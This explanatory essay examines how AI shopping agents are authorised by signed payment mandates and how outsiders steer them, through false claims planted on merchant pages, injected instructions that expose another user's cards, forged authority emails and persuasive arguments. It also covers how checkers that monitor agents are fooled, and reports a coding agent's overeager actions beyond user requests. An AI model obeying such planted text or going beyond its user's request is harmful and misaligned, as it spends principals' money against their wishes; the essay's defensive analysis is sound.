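A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what the principal authorised the agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) dates AP2's first version to 2025 and the current one, which added purchases made while the user is away, to April 2026. The signer's software computes a digital signature from the mandate's text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed since it was signed.

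AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the merchant verifies it. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. The credential provider (the wallet or bank service that holds the card details) verifies it, as does the card network if one is involved.

If the traveller is present, the merchant signs the final order and the traveller approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of that order, so nobody can attach the traveller's approval to a different order.

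If the traveller will be away, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase. When the agent finds a room, it signs "closed" mandates for that booking with its own key and presents both sets. The merchant checks the signatures, the fingerprint and the limits on the order. The credential provider and the network check the limits on the payment, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.

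The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the traveller approved, including whether they authorised 400 euros, and what each party accepted. Nobody can plausibly deny having signed. AP2 doesn't specify how a bank should decide the dispute or how long anyone must keep the records.

This protects well against false claims of authority, at least for payments. If an attacker poses as the employer and emails the agent a new limit of 400 euros, the agent may believe it, but the signed limit doesn't change, and the credential provider will refuse any payment above it.

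This protection doesn't cover steps that come before the mandate. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested AP2's published reference software by planting instructions in product descriptions. The agent looks up payment methods before there is an order to sign, and in 90% of 50 trials it looked up another user's. Their fix has the wallet use the login session to determine whose cards to look up, instead of letting the agent choose the user.

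### A worse room at 199 euros

Suppose the traveller needs a room for one night, approves a list of five rooms and goes into a meeting. One hotel on the list has a quiet room at 180 euros with free cancellation, and a noisy, non-refundable one at 199 euros. The hotel falsely states on its page that it has withdrawn the quiet room and that the noisy one replaces it. The agent relies on this claim and books the noisy room.

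| Limit in the signed mandates | Who checks it | Result for the noisy room |
|---|---|---|
| The seller is the booking site | Merchant | Pass |
| One room from the approved list | Merchant | Pass |
| The total is at most 199 euros | Credential provider and network | Pass |
| The payment goes to the booking site | Credential provider and network | Pass |
| The traveller's agent signed the booking | Everyone who verifies a mandate | Pass |
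| The mandate hasn't expired | Everyone who verifies a mandate | Pass |

Nobody has forged or altered anything signed. The mandates show that the traveller allowed a purchase of this kind, but not that the agent chose sensibly within the limits, because no limit refers to the better room.

A tighter mandate would have stopped the hotel. The example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has a 200-dollar cap and a 199-dollar purchase, but it names a single pair of shoes, so the agent has nothing left to choose. To write a mandate that specific, the traveller would have to pick the room first, which is most of the work they wanted to hand over. Developers can also define new limits, such as a maximum distance from the venue or a right to cancel. But somebody has to supply the actual distance, and if the hotel does, it can pass the check with a false figure.

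Louck and colleagues tested this kind of steering too. They added one false claim to a product description, for example that the more expensive product had replaced a discontinued cheaper one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the default model in AP2's sample agents, recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 cases. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers had refined their wording against undefended agents, so a merchant who took less care with the wording would succeed less often.

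They then checked 68 orders that this attack had corrupted against what the merchant had displayed, including the item, price, payee and total. This check is stricter than AP2 requires, but it rejected none of the orders because each was for a real product at its displayed price.

Limits worked much better against cruder tampering. Across 27 models, a list of allowed payees rejected all 634 orders that sent the money to someone else, and a price ceiling rejected all 534 orders with an inflated price. The ceiling accepted all 597 orders with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. AP2's limit on items should catch these, since it requires the quantities to match, but Louck and colleagues didn't apply it in that test.

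Limits help only if someone sets them. AP2 has two sample shopping agents, and the one for users who are present leaves the list of limits empty. The software finds no violations when the list is empty. The user can still reject the final order, but has to notice what is wrong with it.

Google's AP2 relies on the limits to cap the damage from bad choices and doesn't claim to prevent them. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and every agent as a potential attacker. By that standard the hotel mandate worked, since the traveller lost 19 euros, the right to cancel and a night's sleep, but not 400 euros. A limit of 180 euros would have stopped the booking, but the traveller didn't know the price of the best room when they signed the mandate.

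### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard introduced a similar record, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, says Mastercard developed it with Google. It also has one mode for purchases the user approves directly and another in which the user sets limits and leaves. In the second mode, a merchant can use the record to judge whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

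In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, took AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common specifications. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began work on shared standards for identifying agents (The Straits Times, *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*, 2026). Identifying the agent helps a merchant turn away impostors, but it would not have prevented the noisy room booking, because the traveller's own agent made it.

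EMVCo, which publishes the chip-card specifications, has drafted Intent Services that would let merchants, banks and networks register what a consumer authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a payment. Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments* gives 30 September as the deadline for comments. The draft was still a proposal in early October, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that nobody has to adopt it.

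Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that Mastercard launched a virtual card for agents in September. Cardholders can cap spending, restrict retailers or require their own approval before checkout. Visa was still deploying its equivalent. When Fortune asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard didn't name anyone and pointed to Verifiable Intent as a record of the instructions. The noisy room booking would be an awkward case even with a perfect record, because it followed the instructions.

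### Comparing each step with the request

A different kind of checker compares what the agent is doing with what the user asked for, so it doesn't have to recognise malicious text. If the task is to book a hotel, forwarding the traveller's contacts to a stranger doesn't help with it, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a checker in *The Task Shield*. It uses a language model to pick out the instructions in each message and the agent's proposed tool calls, then to judge whether each one contributes to something the user requested. If one doesn't, the checker sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can continue with the user's task. On AgentDojo, the checker cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1%, and the agent completed 69.8% of the users' tasks. Louck and colleagues put the cost at about a dollar per thousand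 requests, which they consider too much for a payment gateway.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of safeguards from Meta. One of them, AlignmentCheck, uses a second model to read the agent's reasoning and actions during the task and judge whether they still serve the user's goal. In Meta's own test, the best judging models caught more than 80% of hijackings and raised false alarms in fewer than 4% of runs that weren't hijacked. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%.

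Because most web pages contain no attack, even a false-alarm rate just under 4% can make most of a checker's alarms false. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 bookings and meets an attack in ten of them. A checker with these rates would catch about eight attacks and interrupt nearly 400 of the other bookings, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. A traveller who receives every alarm will soon learn to ignore them.

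In 2026, Anthropic reported a much lower false-alarm rate for a checker in Claude Code, its coding agent. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked for. The sample is small and covers overeager behavior rather than attacks by outsiders, but it shows that a checker with few false alarms can still miss many actions it should block.

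Simpler comparisons work badly when the request is vague. Louck and colleagues tried software that measures how closely an order's wording resembles the request's. A request for a category of product, such as "a hotel near the conference", doesn't closely resemble any particular product, so a threshold strict enough to catch an attack also rejected many legitimate orders.

Vagueness is also a problem for language-model checkers. The noisy room is near the conference and costs under 200 euros, so booking it contributes to the task. Task-alignment checkers are best at catching unrelated actions, and they have much less to detect when an attack alters the details of the user's own task. A pass means that the step looked relevant to the request, but whether it was a good step, or the best one, is still a matter of judgement.

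### When the checker is fooled too

A checker needs to know about the quiet room to judge the agent's choice of the noisy one. If it reads the hotel's page, it sees the same false claim that misled the agent, that the quiet room is no longer available. It may then reasonably conclude that the agent chose well.

Having the checker read only the agent's reasoning doesn't solve this. The agent will have written that the hotel withdrew the quiet room, and the claim will then look like something the agent established rather than the hotel's advertising. The checker is also reading text that an outsider influenced, so an attacker who knows about the checker can try to write something that the agent will repeat and the checker will accept.

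Anthropic's checker for Claude Code avoids much of this by reading mainly the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. Text on a web page can't mislead the checker if the checker never reads it. But the checker also lacks the information to tell why an unusual step might be necessary, for example because the booking site now requires guests to register first. In the case of the noisy room, it would read a request for a hotel under 200 euros and a booking at 199, and would have no reason to flag the booking.

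A check is less reliable when the checker uses the same model as the agent. Louck and colleagues tested their strongest false claim on the premium version of Google's consumer assistant, which retrieved it from a web page. In one of 13 trials, the assistant identified the text as a probable test of its resistance to prompt injection. It followed the claim in 11 of the other 12. A checker built on that model and shown the same page would probably have missed most of these cases too.

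A checker from another company may do better. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all the false claims that misled the Google models, partly because it treated them as something to verify. It sometimes proposed checking availability with the merchant, which is sensible but of limited use when the merchant made the claim. But models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so the developer has to test the agent and its checker together. Noticing a fraud also isn't enough. The newsroom's supervising agent questioned board minutes and later accepted them anyway.

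A checker can ignore the hotel's text and look only at prices. Louck and colleagues proposed a rule that finds the cheapest product meeting the user's firm requirements and asks the user to confirm anything more expensive. It flagged all 68 of the corrupted orders that had passed the structural checks. In a set of 24 legitimate requests where a more expensive product was the right choice, it also asked for confirmation on all 16 that stated no budget, but on none of the 8 that did.

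Stating a budget would weaken the traveller's protection, although Louck and colleagues conclude that it removes needless interruptions without doing so. Their rule treats anything within a stated budget as already approved, so a limit of 199 euros would prevent the question about the noisy room. The rule also can't flag a worse room at the same price as the better one. Requiring approval for every room that costs more than the cheapest would catch the switch from 180 to 199 euros, but it would also interrupt the traveller whenever they had a good reason to pay more.

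### When to ask the principal, and what to show

No record or checker can show that the traveller has changed their mind, so the agent has to ask. AP2 includes several points at which it can do so.

Before the traveller leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the traveller confirms, for example with a fingerprint. This catches early misunderstandings, such as taking 200 euros to cover the whole stay, but not anything a hotel's page does later. A merchant who isn't sure it can meet the request can call the traveller back. An honest hotel might do this when the quiet room really has gone, but a dishonest one has no reason to. Banks and wallets can also challenge a payment, which the traveller answers on a trusted surface such as a banking app.

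It makes sense for the agent to ask the principal when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and when something the agent read has changed what the task seems to require. A notice that the conference has moved across town is the second kind of case, even if every hotel there is within budget. A room with free cancellation needs less caution, because the agent can book it and tell the traveller, who then has time to object.

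The content of the traveller's confirmation screen matters as much as its timing. A screen that lists a standard room for 199 euros, payable to the booking site, is accurate but gives no hint of a problem. A more useful screen would show that the agent passed over a room at 180 euros, that its only reason was a statement on the hotel's own page, and that the new room is non-refundable. The traveller could then check the claim or pick another hotel.

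Ordinary software can supply the prices, the cancellation terms and the address of the page. The reason for the choice has to come from the agent, and an agent that believes a false claim will explain its choice confidently. The screen should therefore label the reason as the agent's and show where it came from. Even then, approval proves only that the traveller accepted what was on the screen, not that the facts were true or that the traveller read them.

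### Approval fatigue

People say they want to make the final decision. In PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Sataua cites research commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide in which 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance. These answers show what people would like, but not how carefully they read approval requests when they receive many in a day.

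Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were probably fine, so this doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention. But someone who nearly always approves has little practice at refusing, and approving gets the job done sooner.

Web browsers provide better evidence. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, and Firefox users 33%, possibly because Firefox could remember a site the user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. So people don't ignore every warning, and the design and frequency of warnings seem to strongly affect how they respond.

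Attackers can also cause fatigue deliberately. In 2022, an attacker with an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. An outsider who can make an agent repeatedly ask a traveller for approval could do the same. The software should limit repeated requests and treat a refusal as final until the traveller reopens the matter.

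The needless requests in the price test show how a good mandate can help. If the traveller's limits already settle the routine cases, the agent has fewer reasons to interrupt, and each interruption deserves more attention. The limits have to be narrow enough that any booking they allow is acceptable. Otherwise the traveller is still approving bookings carelessly, but all at once.

### Confirming a claim of new authority

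The agent can't tell that the message about a 400-euro limit is forged just by studying it, because a good forgery looks like a real message. It also shouldn't check by replying to the sender or calling a number in the message, since a forger would confirm it.

The agent needs a confirmation channel that the traveller or employer set up before the message arrived and that the sender can't write to. This could be the traveller's banking app or a contact from the employer's staff directory. With mandates, the confirmation can be a new signed limit, which leaves the agent nothing to interpret. The old limit applies unless the credential provider receives a valid signature for 400 euros.

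Checking a request through a different medium isn't enough if whoever sent the request also arranged the check. In 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call that seemed like independent confirmation, but the fraudsters had arranged it using deepfakes of senior colleagues, and the employee sent them about 25 million dollars. Calling a colleague on a number already in the company's directory would have been a much better test.

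A separate channel establishes that the request reached the right person and that the answer came from them, but not that they are entitled to decide. The traveller can confirm that they want a 400-euro room, but if the employer is paying, the travel department may have to approve it. A separate channel also doesn't protect someone the outsider has already deceived. A traveller who has read the same forged email may approve the new limit in good faith.

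If the person who can confirm the new limit is unreachable, perhaps because they are also on a plane, the agent should keep to the old one, since an unconfirmed claim gives it no new authority. If rooms are selling out, it can reserve a refundable one for under 200 euros and wait until the traveller lands to decide on a more expensive one.

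## Can an agent tell an honest argument about its principal's wishes from a manipulative one?

A signature can show who set a spending limit, and a confirmation screen can show the traveller where a claim came from, but neither is much help against an argument. Suppose a hotel's page has a passage for AI agents, which argues that conference speakers underrate sleep and would, on reflection, want the quiet suite at 260 euros. The agent has to work out whether it has learned something about what the traveller wants or has only been persuaded to book the suite.

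In 2021, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about a much larger version of this problem in the comments on Christiano's story about how AI might go wrong. Most people in the story never encountered manipulative AI-written content, and Dai asked how they could avoid it without blocking all outside communication. Christiano replied that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. Dai didn't see how such a system could tell a manipulative conversation about right and wrong from an ordinary one.

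### What the principal would think on reflection

Christiano started from a simple case. X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal reflection, for example about whether a good night's sleep is worth spending 60 euros over the limit. Nobody can carry out that reflection, so the person's AI observes X′, the judgment they actually reach, and acts on X″, its best estimate of X. An attacker sends the person a message designed to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well.

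If the AI knows what the attacker knows, Christiano argued, the message can't push X″ in any direction that the attacker can predict. This follows from a basic rule of probability. Someone who updates correctly can't expect their own estimate to rise, because if they could, they should have raised it already. Writing E for the average expected value, the argument is:

E[X″ after the message | what the attacker knows] = E[X | what the attacker knows] = E[X″ before the message | what the attacker knows]

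Both equalities hold because the AI's information includes the attacker's. The attacker can't foresee a change that the AI hasn't already allowed for.

Christiano also concluded that if reading the message shifts X′ in a direction the attacker can predict, the AI knows that X′ has become a worse guide to X. Suppose the traveller reads the hotel's passage, finds it convincing and asks for the suite. By this reasoning, the agent should treat the request as weaker evidence of what the traveller would want on reflection, even though it is supposed to obey. An agent that acted on this reasoning would sometimes overrule its principal, and an outsider could attack it by persuading it that a sound instruction came from a manipulated person.

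Christiano listed this problem as one of three complications. An AI that defers to someone doesn't simply treat that person's judgment as evidence about X. It might warn the traveller about the passage and then book the suite anyway, in which case the hotel has succeeded.

Nobody has defined the ideal process of reflection, which adds another complication. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* considers whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and suggests that there may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. People may still care about extending them in their own way, without a clear idea of what that way is. If so, X has no definite value, and the AI can't identify manipulation by measuring how far an argument moves someone from X.

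Finally, other people's behaviour is evidence about X, and the attacker may know things about those people that the AI doesn't. For instance, a hotel would know that the delighted speakers quoted on its page had stayed for free.

### The argument with numbers

A small example, with figures that are not Christiano's, shows why equal knowledge matters. Suppose the traveller would, on reflection, want either A (the room within the limit) or B (the suite), and the agent initially considers them equally likely. An honest adviser who knows the traveller a little writes "B" with probability 0.8 if B is right and 0.2 if A is right. An agent that reads "B" and assumes it came from such an adviser raises its probability for B from 0.5 to 0.8.

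Now suppose half of all messages come from an attacker who always writes "B". A "B" message arrives with probability 0.9 if B is right (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) and 0.6 if A is right (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1). The agent's belief in B should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the attacker writes a share q of the messages, the agent's belief in B after a "B" message should be (0.8 + 0.2q) ÷ (1 + q).

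| Share of messages from attackers | Belief in B after a "B" message |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| All | 0.50 |

On average, this agent isn't fooled. When attackers write half the messages, three-quarters of all messages are "B" and leave its belief in B at 0.6, while the rest are "A" and leave it at 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. But attackers know which messages are theirs, and each of those raises the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.6, whether or not B is right. Honest advisers are worse off, because their messages leave the belief at an average of 0.4.

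The attacker gains because the premise of equal knowledge doesn't hold. An agent that knew who had written each message would stay at 0.5 after the attacker's message and move to 0.8 after an honest "B". But unequal knowledge alone isn't a sign of manipulation. A conference organiser who knows that the venue has changed can also predict how her message will affect the agent, and the agent should read it because she knows something it doesn't.

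A rise to 0.6 is enough to change the booking if the agent picks the more likely option. A more cautious agent might pay for the suite only if its belief in B exceeded 0.7. Once attackers wrote a fifth of the messages, neither they nor honest advisers could persuade this agent to book the suite. An outsider can therefore make the agent ignore good advice by adding enough bad advice.

The agent also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how common attackers are. If it assumes 10% when the true share is 50%, each "B" message raises its belief to about 0.75, and its average belief over all messages rises to 0.61, so it is wrong on average as well as in particular cases.

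The sender's identity matters even more when messages are repeated. Suppose each honest message is a fresh judgment and half of all senders are attackers. Ten "B" messages from ten unrelated senders should raise the agent's belief in B to 0.98. Ten from the same sender should raise it only to about 0.53, because an honest adviser would probably have written "A" at least once. An attacker therefore gains a great deal by posing as ten people, and the agent's best defence is being able to tell senders apart.

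### Arguments that change how evidence is read

In the example, the agent knows how to interpret a message because it knows the figures 0.8 and 0.2. Arguments are often meant to change those figures. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) analyse persuaders who offer a new way to organise past data rather than new data. The persuader proposes a likelihood function, a rule for how probable the data would be under each possible truth.

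Suppose the traveller has turned down three expensive rooms in the past year, and that someone who would want A is twice as likely to make each refusal as someone who would want B. The refusals lower the agent's belief in B from 0.5 to 0.11. The hotel might then suggest on its page that frequent speakers save money on ordinary trips so they can spend more when they give a talk. If this persuades the agent that the refusals were equally likely either way, its belief in B returns to 0.5. The hotel hasn't added or denied any fact about the traveller, so checking the facts about those three rooms would find nothing wrong.

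Hearing from someone honest doesn't always fix this. In one example from research on this kind of persuasion, a persuader interprets a politician's record to make victory look likely. Hearing from a truthful person as well helps the audience when the politician's real chances are poor, but makes little difference otherwise.

The agent can at least test the hotel's theory on evidence it wasn't designed to explain. If the traveller also chose cheap rooms before earlier talks, the theory looks weak. If the agent has no record of earlier talks, it has only a plausible story from a hotel that profits if the agent believes it, and it should ask the traveller.

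### Does catching manipulation take the same skill as producing it?

Christiano thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. The clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one that seems most likely to work. A defender who predicts people's reactions equally well will make the same prediction about that message, and can filter it out or add a warning.

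A defender can rehearse on a copy of the agent too, by showing it a suspicious page to see what it does. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* proposes something similar for people. AI systems would search for techniques that manipulate humans, then develop defences against them. The search would cover only techniques that humans can understand, so people could check a random sample of the results, but it would miss any that are too complicated for a person to follow. The paper says this might achieve a lot or very little, and calls for experiments.

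Predicting a message's effect is also not enough to detect manipulation, since a good argument for the suite and a manipulative one both lead to choosing the suite. Christiano's defender has to recognise that the manipulative message works for a reason the person wouldn't endorse. Christiano thought this was harder to define when there is no clear line between manipulation and deliberation, but that attack and defence would still require roughly equal skill.

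He then described a case that challenges his own claim. An attacker drafts several messages that an honest person might plausibly write and sends whichever best advances the attacker's conclusion. Only the selection is unnatural, and the defender doesn't see the rejected drafts, so it can't tell whether the attacker selected the message or the discussion is heading towards a sound conclusion.

Christiano expected the pattern to show up after a few messages, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose honest remarks push a listener randomly in either direction, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. If an attacker writes ten such remarks and sends the one that pushes furthest in the direction they want, it will push about 1.5 units on average. About one honest remark in 16 pushes that far, so a single message wouldn't stand out. But 20 messages selected this way add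 up to about 31 units, while 20 honest ones would typically drift by only 4 or 5.

That would help in a long conversation, such as the 140 messages it took to wear down the newsroom's vending agent. It wouldn't help an agent that reads a single hotel page, although an operator who compared the records of thousands of agents might see a pattern. The calculation also assumes that honest remarks cancel out, but if the evidence favours the suite, an honest adviser's remarks will consistently favour it too.

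Christiano thought this difficulty could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't. That may be unusual for someone reflecting on their own values, but it is normal for an agent running an errand, because the agent reads the hotel's page to learn what the hotel knows.

### Errors that nobody can detect yet

Dai imagined a more patient attacker, who tells their AI assistant to talk to Paul in their name, for years if necessary, to make him as likely as possible to adopt a certain moral theory and spread it to his friends. The assistant tries to avoid setting off Paul's filters. Its messages look like ordinary philosophical conversation, and any errors in them are ones that neither Paul nor his AI can detect.

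Dai thought that detecting manipulative arguments would require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions. Matching the attacker's skill wouldn't be enough, because the attacker only has to notice that an argument works. If Dai is right, a defence could take a long time to develop, since philosophers have worked for decades on comparable subjects, such as the foundations of ethics and mathematics, without settling them.

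He also imagined a filter that tried to work without that understanding. Paul's AI could model what an uncompromised Dai would say, and treat anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had compromised him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Before Dai sent Paul a new idea, Dai's own AI might warn him that the message would make Paul's AI more suspicious and more likely to block him. People would learn to say what the filters expected, and the filters would begin to steer moral progress. If the filters were bad, people might be unable to work together to improve them, because any suggested improvement could be part of an attack.

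Suppose the traveller reads about climate change, decides to stop flying, and asks for a 14-hour train journey. An agent that compares requests with past behaviour might query this one or treat it as forged, because the traveller has always flown before. The notes to a 2026 podcast from Forethought, a research organisation, raise the related worry that rejecting the results of AI systems' moral reasoning because they look "weird" to humans could lock in something mediocre.

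Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind. He preferred to look at what a message would do rather than guess whether its sender was malicious or compromised. But he later agreed that in the case Dai was describing, his approach would look a lot like Dai's filter.

The disagreement was partly about scope. Christiano had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business, where an attack usually has an obvious remedy. For example, the AI can explain why a claim is false or help its user stick to a policy on threats. He expected people to leave the hardest moral questions until after the period of rapid technological change.

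Most errands are ordinary business in this sense. The traveller can say whether they wanted the suite, so a developer could train an agent on many such answers and measure how often it misread people. Moral philosophy has no comparable check. A model trained on philosophers' ratings of its arguments learns to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be correct. Even the traveller's answer is an imperfect check, because someone who slept well in a suite may be glad of it without having wanted to pay for it.

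### Some values are easier to argue for

In his 2019 essay, Christiano also described "asymmetric persuasion", which he credited Dai with emphasising. It may be easier to talk people into some values than others. For example, a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win converts more easily than a subtle set of values that takes a book to explain. People who hold the simple view can then spread it by persuasion, a strategy their opponents can't copy.

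This problem can arise whenever people argue with one another, whereas the fragility of goals that depend on what a person wants requires a powerful AI system with a human behind it. Christiano therefore considered this problem the more important of the two. He had mixed feelings about people being swayed by arguments, since he endorsed some kinds of argument and wanted people to be open to them. But if a brute-force search found an argument that could convince someone to maximise complexity, he wouldn't conclude that their decision to do so was probably fine.

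One-sidedness matters because the effects of opposing attackers cancel out on average. Suppose that in the numerical example attackers still write half the messages, but half of the attackers always write "B" and the other half always write "A". A "B" message now raises the agent's belief to 0.65 and an "A" message lowers it to 0.35, so each attacker still has a predictable effect. When every attacker writes "B", only the agent's own discount offsets their effects.

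Commercial persuasion is often one-sided. Hotels compete on price, so the traveller's agent may well find an argument for a cheaper room, but hardly anyone makes money by arguing that the traveller would rather stay at home and give the talk by video. An agent can correct for this if it knows which conclusions attract the most advocates and which are easiest to make sound good. If it judges arguments only by how convincing they seem, it will favour the view that is easiest to argue for.

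### A letter that could have argued the opposite

Dai returned to the problem in a discussion under a post by Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that an AI system can't be both very powerful and safe unless it learns human values. Dai worried that an AI might be unable to tell sound or well-meant philosophy from philosophy optimised to persuade. Careless people would then fall for manipulative messages, and careful people would stop discussing philosophy with others.

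Another AI safety researcher hoped that an AI could recognise when someone had optimised an argument for persuasion, or at least argue the other side just as persuasively. The AI could tell its user that a letter looked one-sided because it left out strong counterarguments. Or it could say that a different letter might have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one.

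Dai replied that bad counterarguments can persuade people too. A capable AI will therefore be able to find a persuasive counterargument to almost anything, including the truth, so it will put its warning on every letter, and the warning won't help the recipient tell honest letters from manipulative ones. Reading the counterarguments might also be unsafe, and friends might stop sending their ideas for fear that the recipient's AI would talk them into the opposite view.

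This is a strong objection to using the warning as a manipulation detector, but the test can still show how easily the agent is persuaded. The traveller's agent could have one fresh copy of itself read the hotel's passage and another read an equally polished passage arguing that speakers sleep badly in unfamiliar luxury and prefer a plain room. If both copies are convinced, the agent is easy to persuade on this subject and should give little weight to either passage. It could then go back to the 200-euro limit or ask the traveller. The drawback is that it would sometimes ignore a true argument because someone could write a persuasive false one.

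The two researchers disagreed widely about how serious the risk was. Dai's correspondent put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at about one in a thousand, and thought the risk from AI systems with the wrong intentions was about 100 times greater. Dai put that ratio between 1 and 5. The correspondent called the figures behind the estimate "very fake numbers", and the gap mainly shows how little evidence either of them had.

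### Refusing to learn values from strangers

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano suggested a way for people to protect themselves without cutting off all outside contact. A person could tell their AI not to treat untrusted data as evidence about what is good, and rely on carefully chosen data for any new moral progress. The AI could still use untrusted text for other purposes.

This rule is attractive for an errand. The traveller's agent could use a hotel's page for facts about beds, prices and cancellation terms, and ignore anything on it about what speakers really want. It would learn the traveller's wishes from the traveller, their past choices and perhaps a few people they had named. The hotel's argument about sleep would have no effect, however well written, and the agent wouldn't have to decide whether it was honest.

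The rule excludes some good advice. A traveller who has just started using a wheelchair may not know what to ask a hotel, and the agent could learn far more from a forum where wheelchair users discuss their trips than from the traveller's past bookings. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent couldn't use the forum to work out what this traveller would want. It could show the traveller the advice and ask what they want, which keeps most of the benefit but takes more of the traveller's time and exposes them to whatever an outsider has posted.

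Facts are also hard to separate from values. The statement that a room overlooks a nightclub is about the room, but the agent will use it because it already believes the traveller wants to sleep. Even if the rule stops a hotel from arguing about the traveller's wishes, the hotel can still influence the agent by choosing which facts to mention or by making some up.

The loss is much greater for moral questions, because people learn a great deal about what is good from others they have no particular reason to trust. In another essay from 2021, Christiano described conversation as a critical part of deliberation because it lets people reconcile conflicting desires, benefit from experience they lack and hear the best case for a view from someone who believes it. But it also gives each side a chance to mislead the other. He considered having groups think separately for a long time, or agree to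 rules against manipulation, but found no fully satisfactory answer. Groups that separated might not be able to trust each other when they met again.

Christiano was also unsure that people would accept the restriction. After the exchange with Dai, he worried that people would keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them. He worried less that communities would fail to recover mutual trust later. In the discussion of his essay, he guessed that the future would lose about 20% of its potential value to failures of deliberation, half of it through mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid. Dai thought the loss would easily exceed 50%.

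Neither side seems to have settled the matter since. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's 2026 interview with Dai, covers how worried people should be about superhuman persuasion and whether they need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Why believe someone who wants something?

An agent that can't judge whether an argument is honest can still ask why its author would have made it if it were false. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* reviews five explanations for why people listen to someone they know wants to change their minds. The message may be easier to send if the sender has favourable information. The sender and listener may share an interest, or the message may contain information that the listener can verify. The sender may care about a reputation for honesty or competence, or may have committed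 in advance to a way of deciding what to say.

The hotel's passage about sleep does badly on all of these. It takes no effort to write, the hotel earns more if the agent believes it, and the agent can't verify what this traveller would want. The hotel's reputation gives it little reason to be honest, because a guest who never sees the passage can't blame the hotel for it. The same argument in the same words would do much better coming from a colleague who is splitting the bill and has shared a hotel with the traveller before.

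Outsiders can also stake money on their claims. Christiano imagined that people who wanted his attention would usually have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so that attackers would lose something even if his defences caught only a few attacks. Suppose a hotel gains 19 euros each time it steers an agent to a worse room, and one misled traveller in ten notices and complains. The hotel loses money by cheating if each successful complaint costs it more than 190 euros. An honest hotel pays almost nothing, as long as whoever rules on the complaints can tell a misleading claim from a disappointing room.

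This works for bookings, where the traveller finds out within a day or two what the room was like. It offers little protection against Dai's patient philosopher, because if Paul comes to believe the theory, he won't complain.
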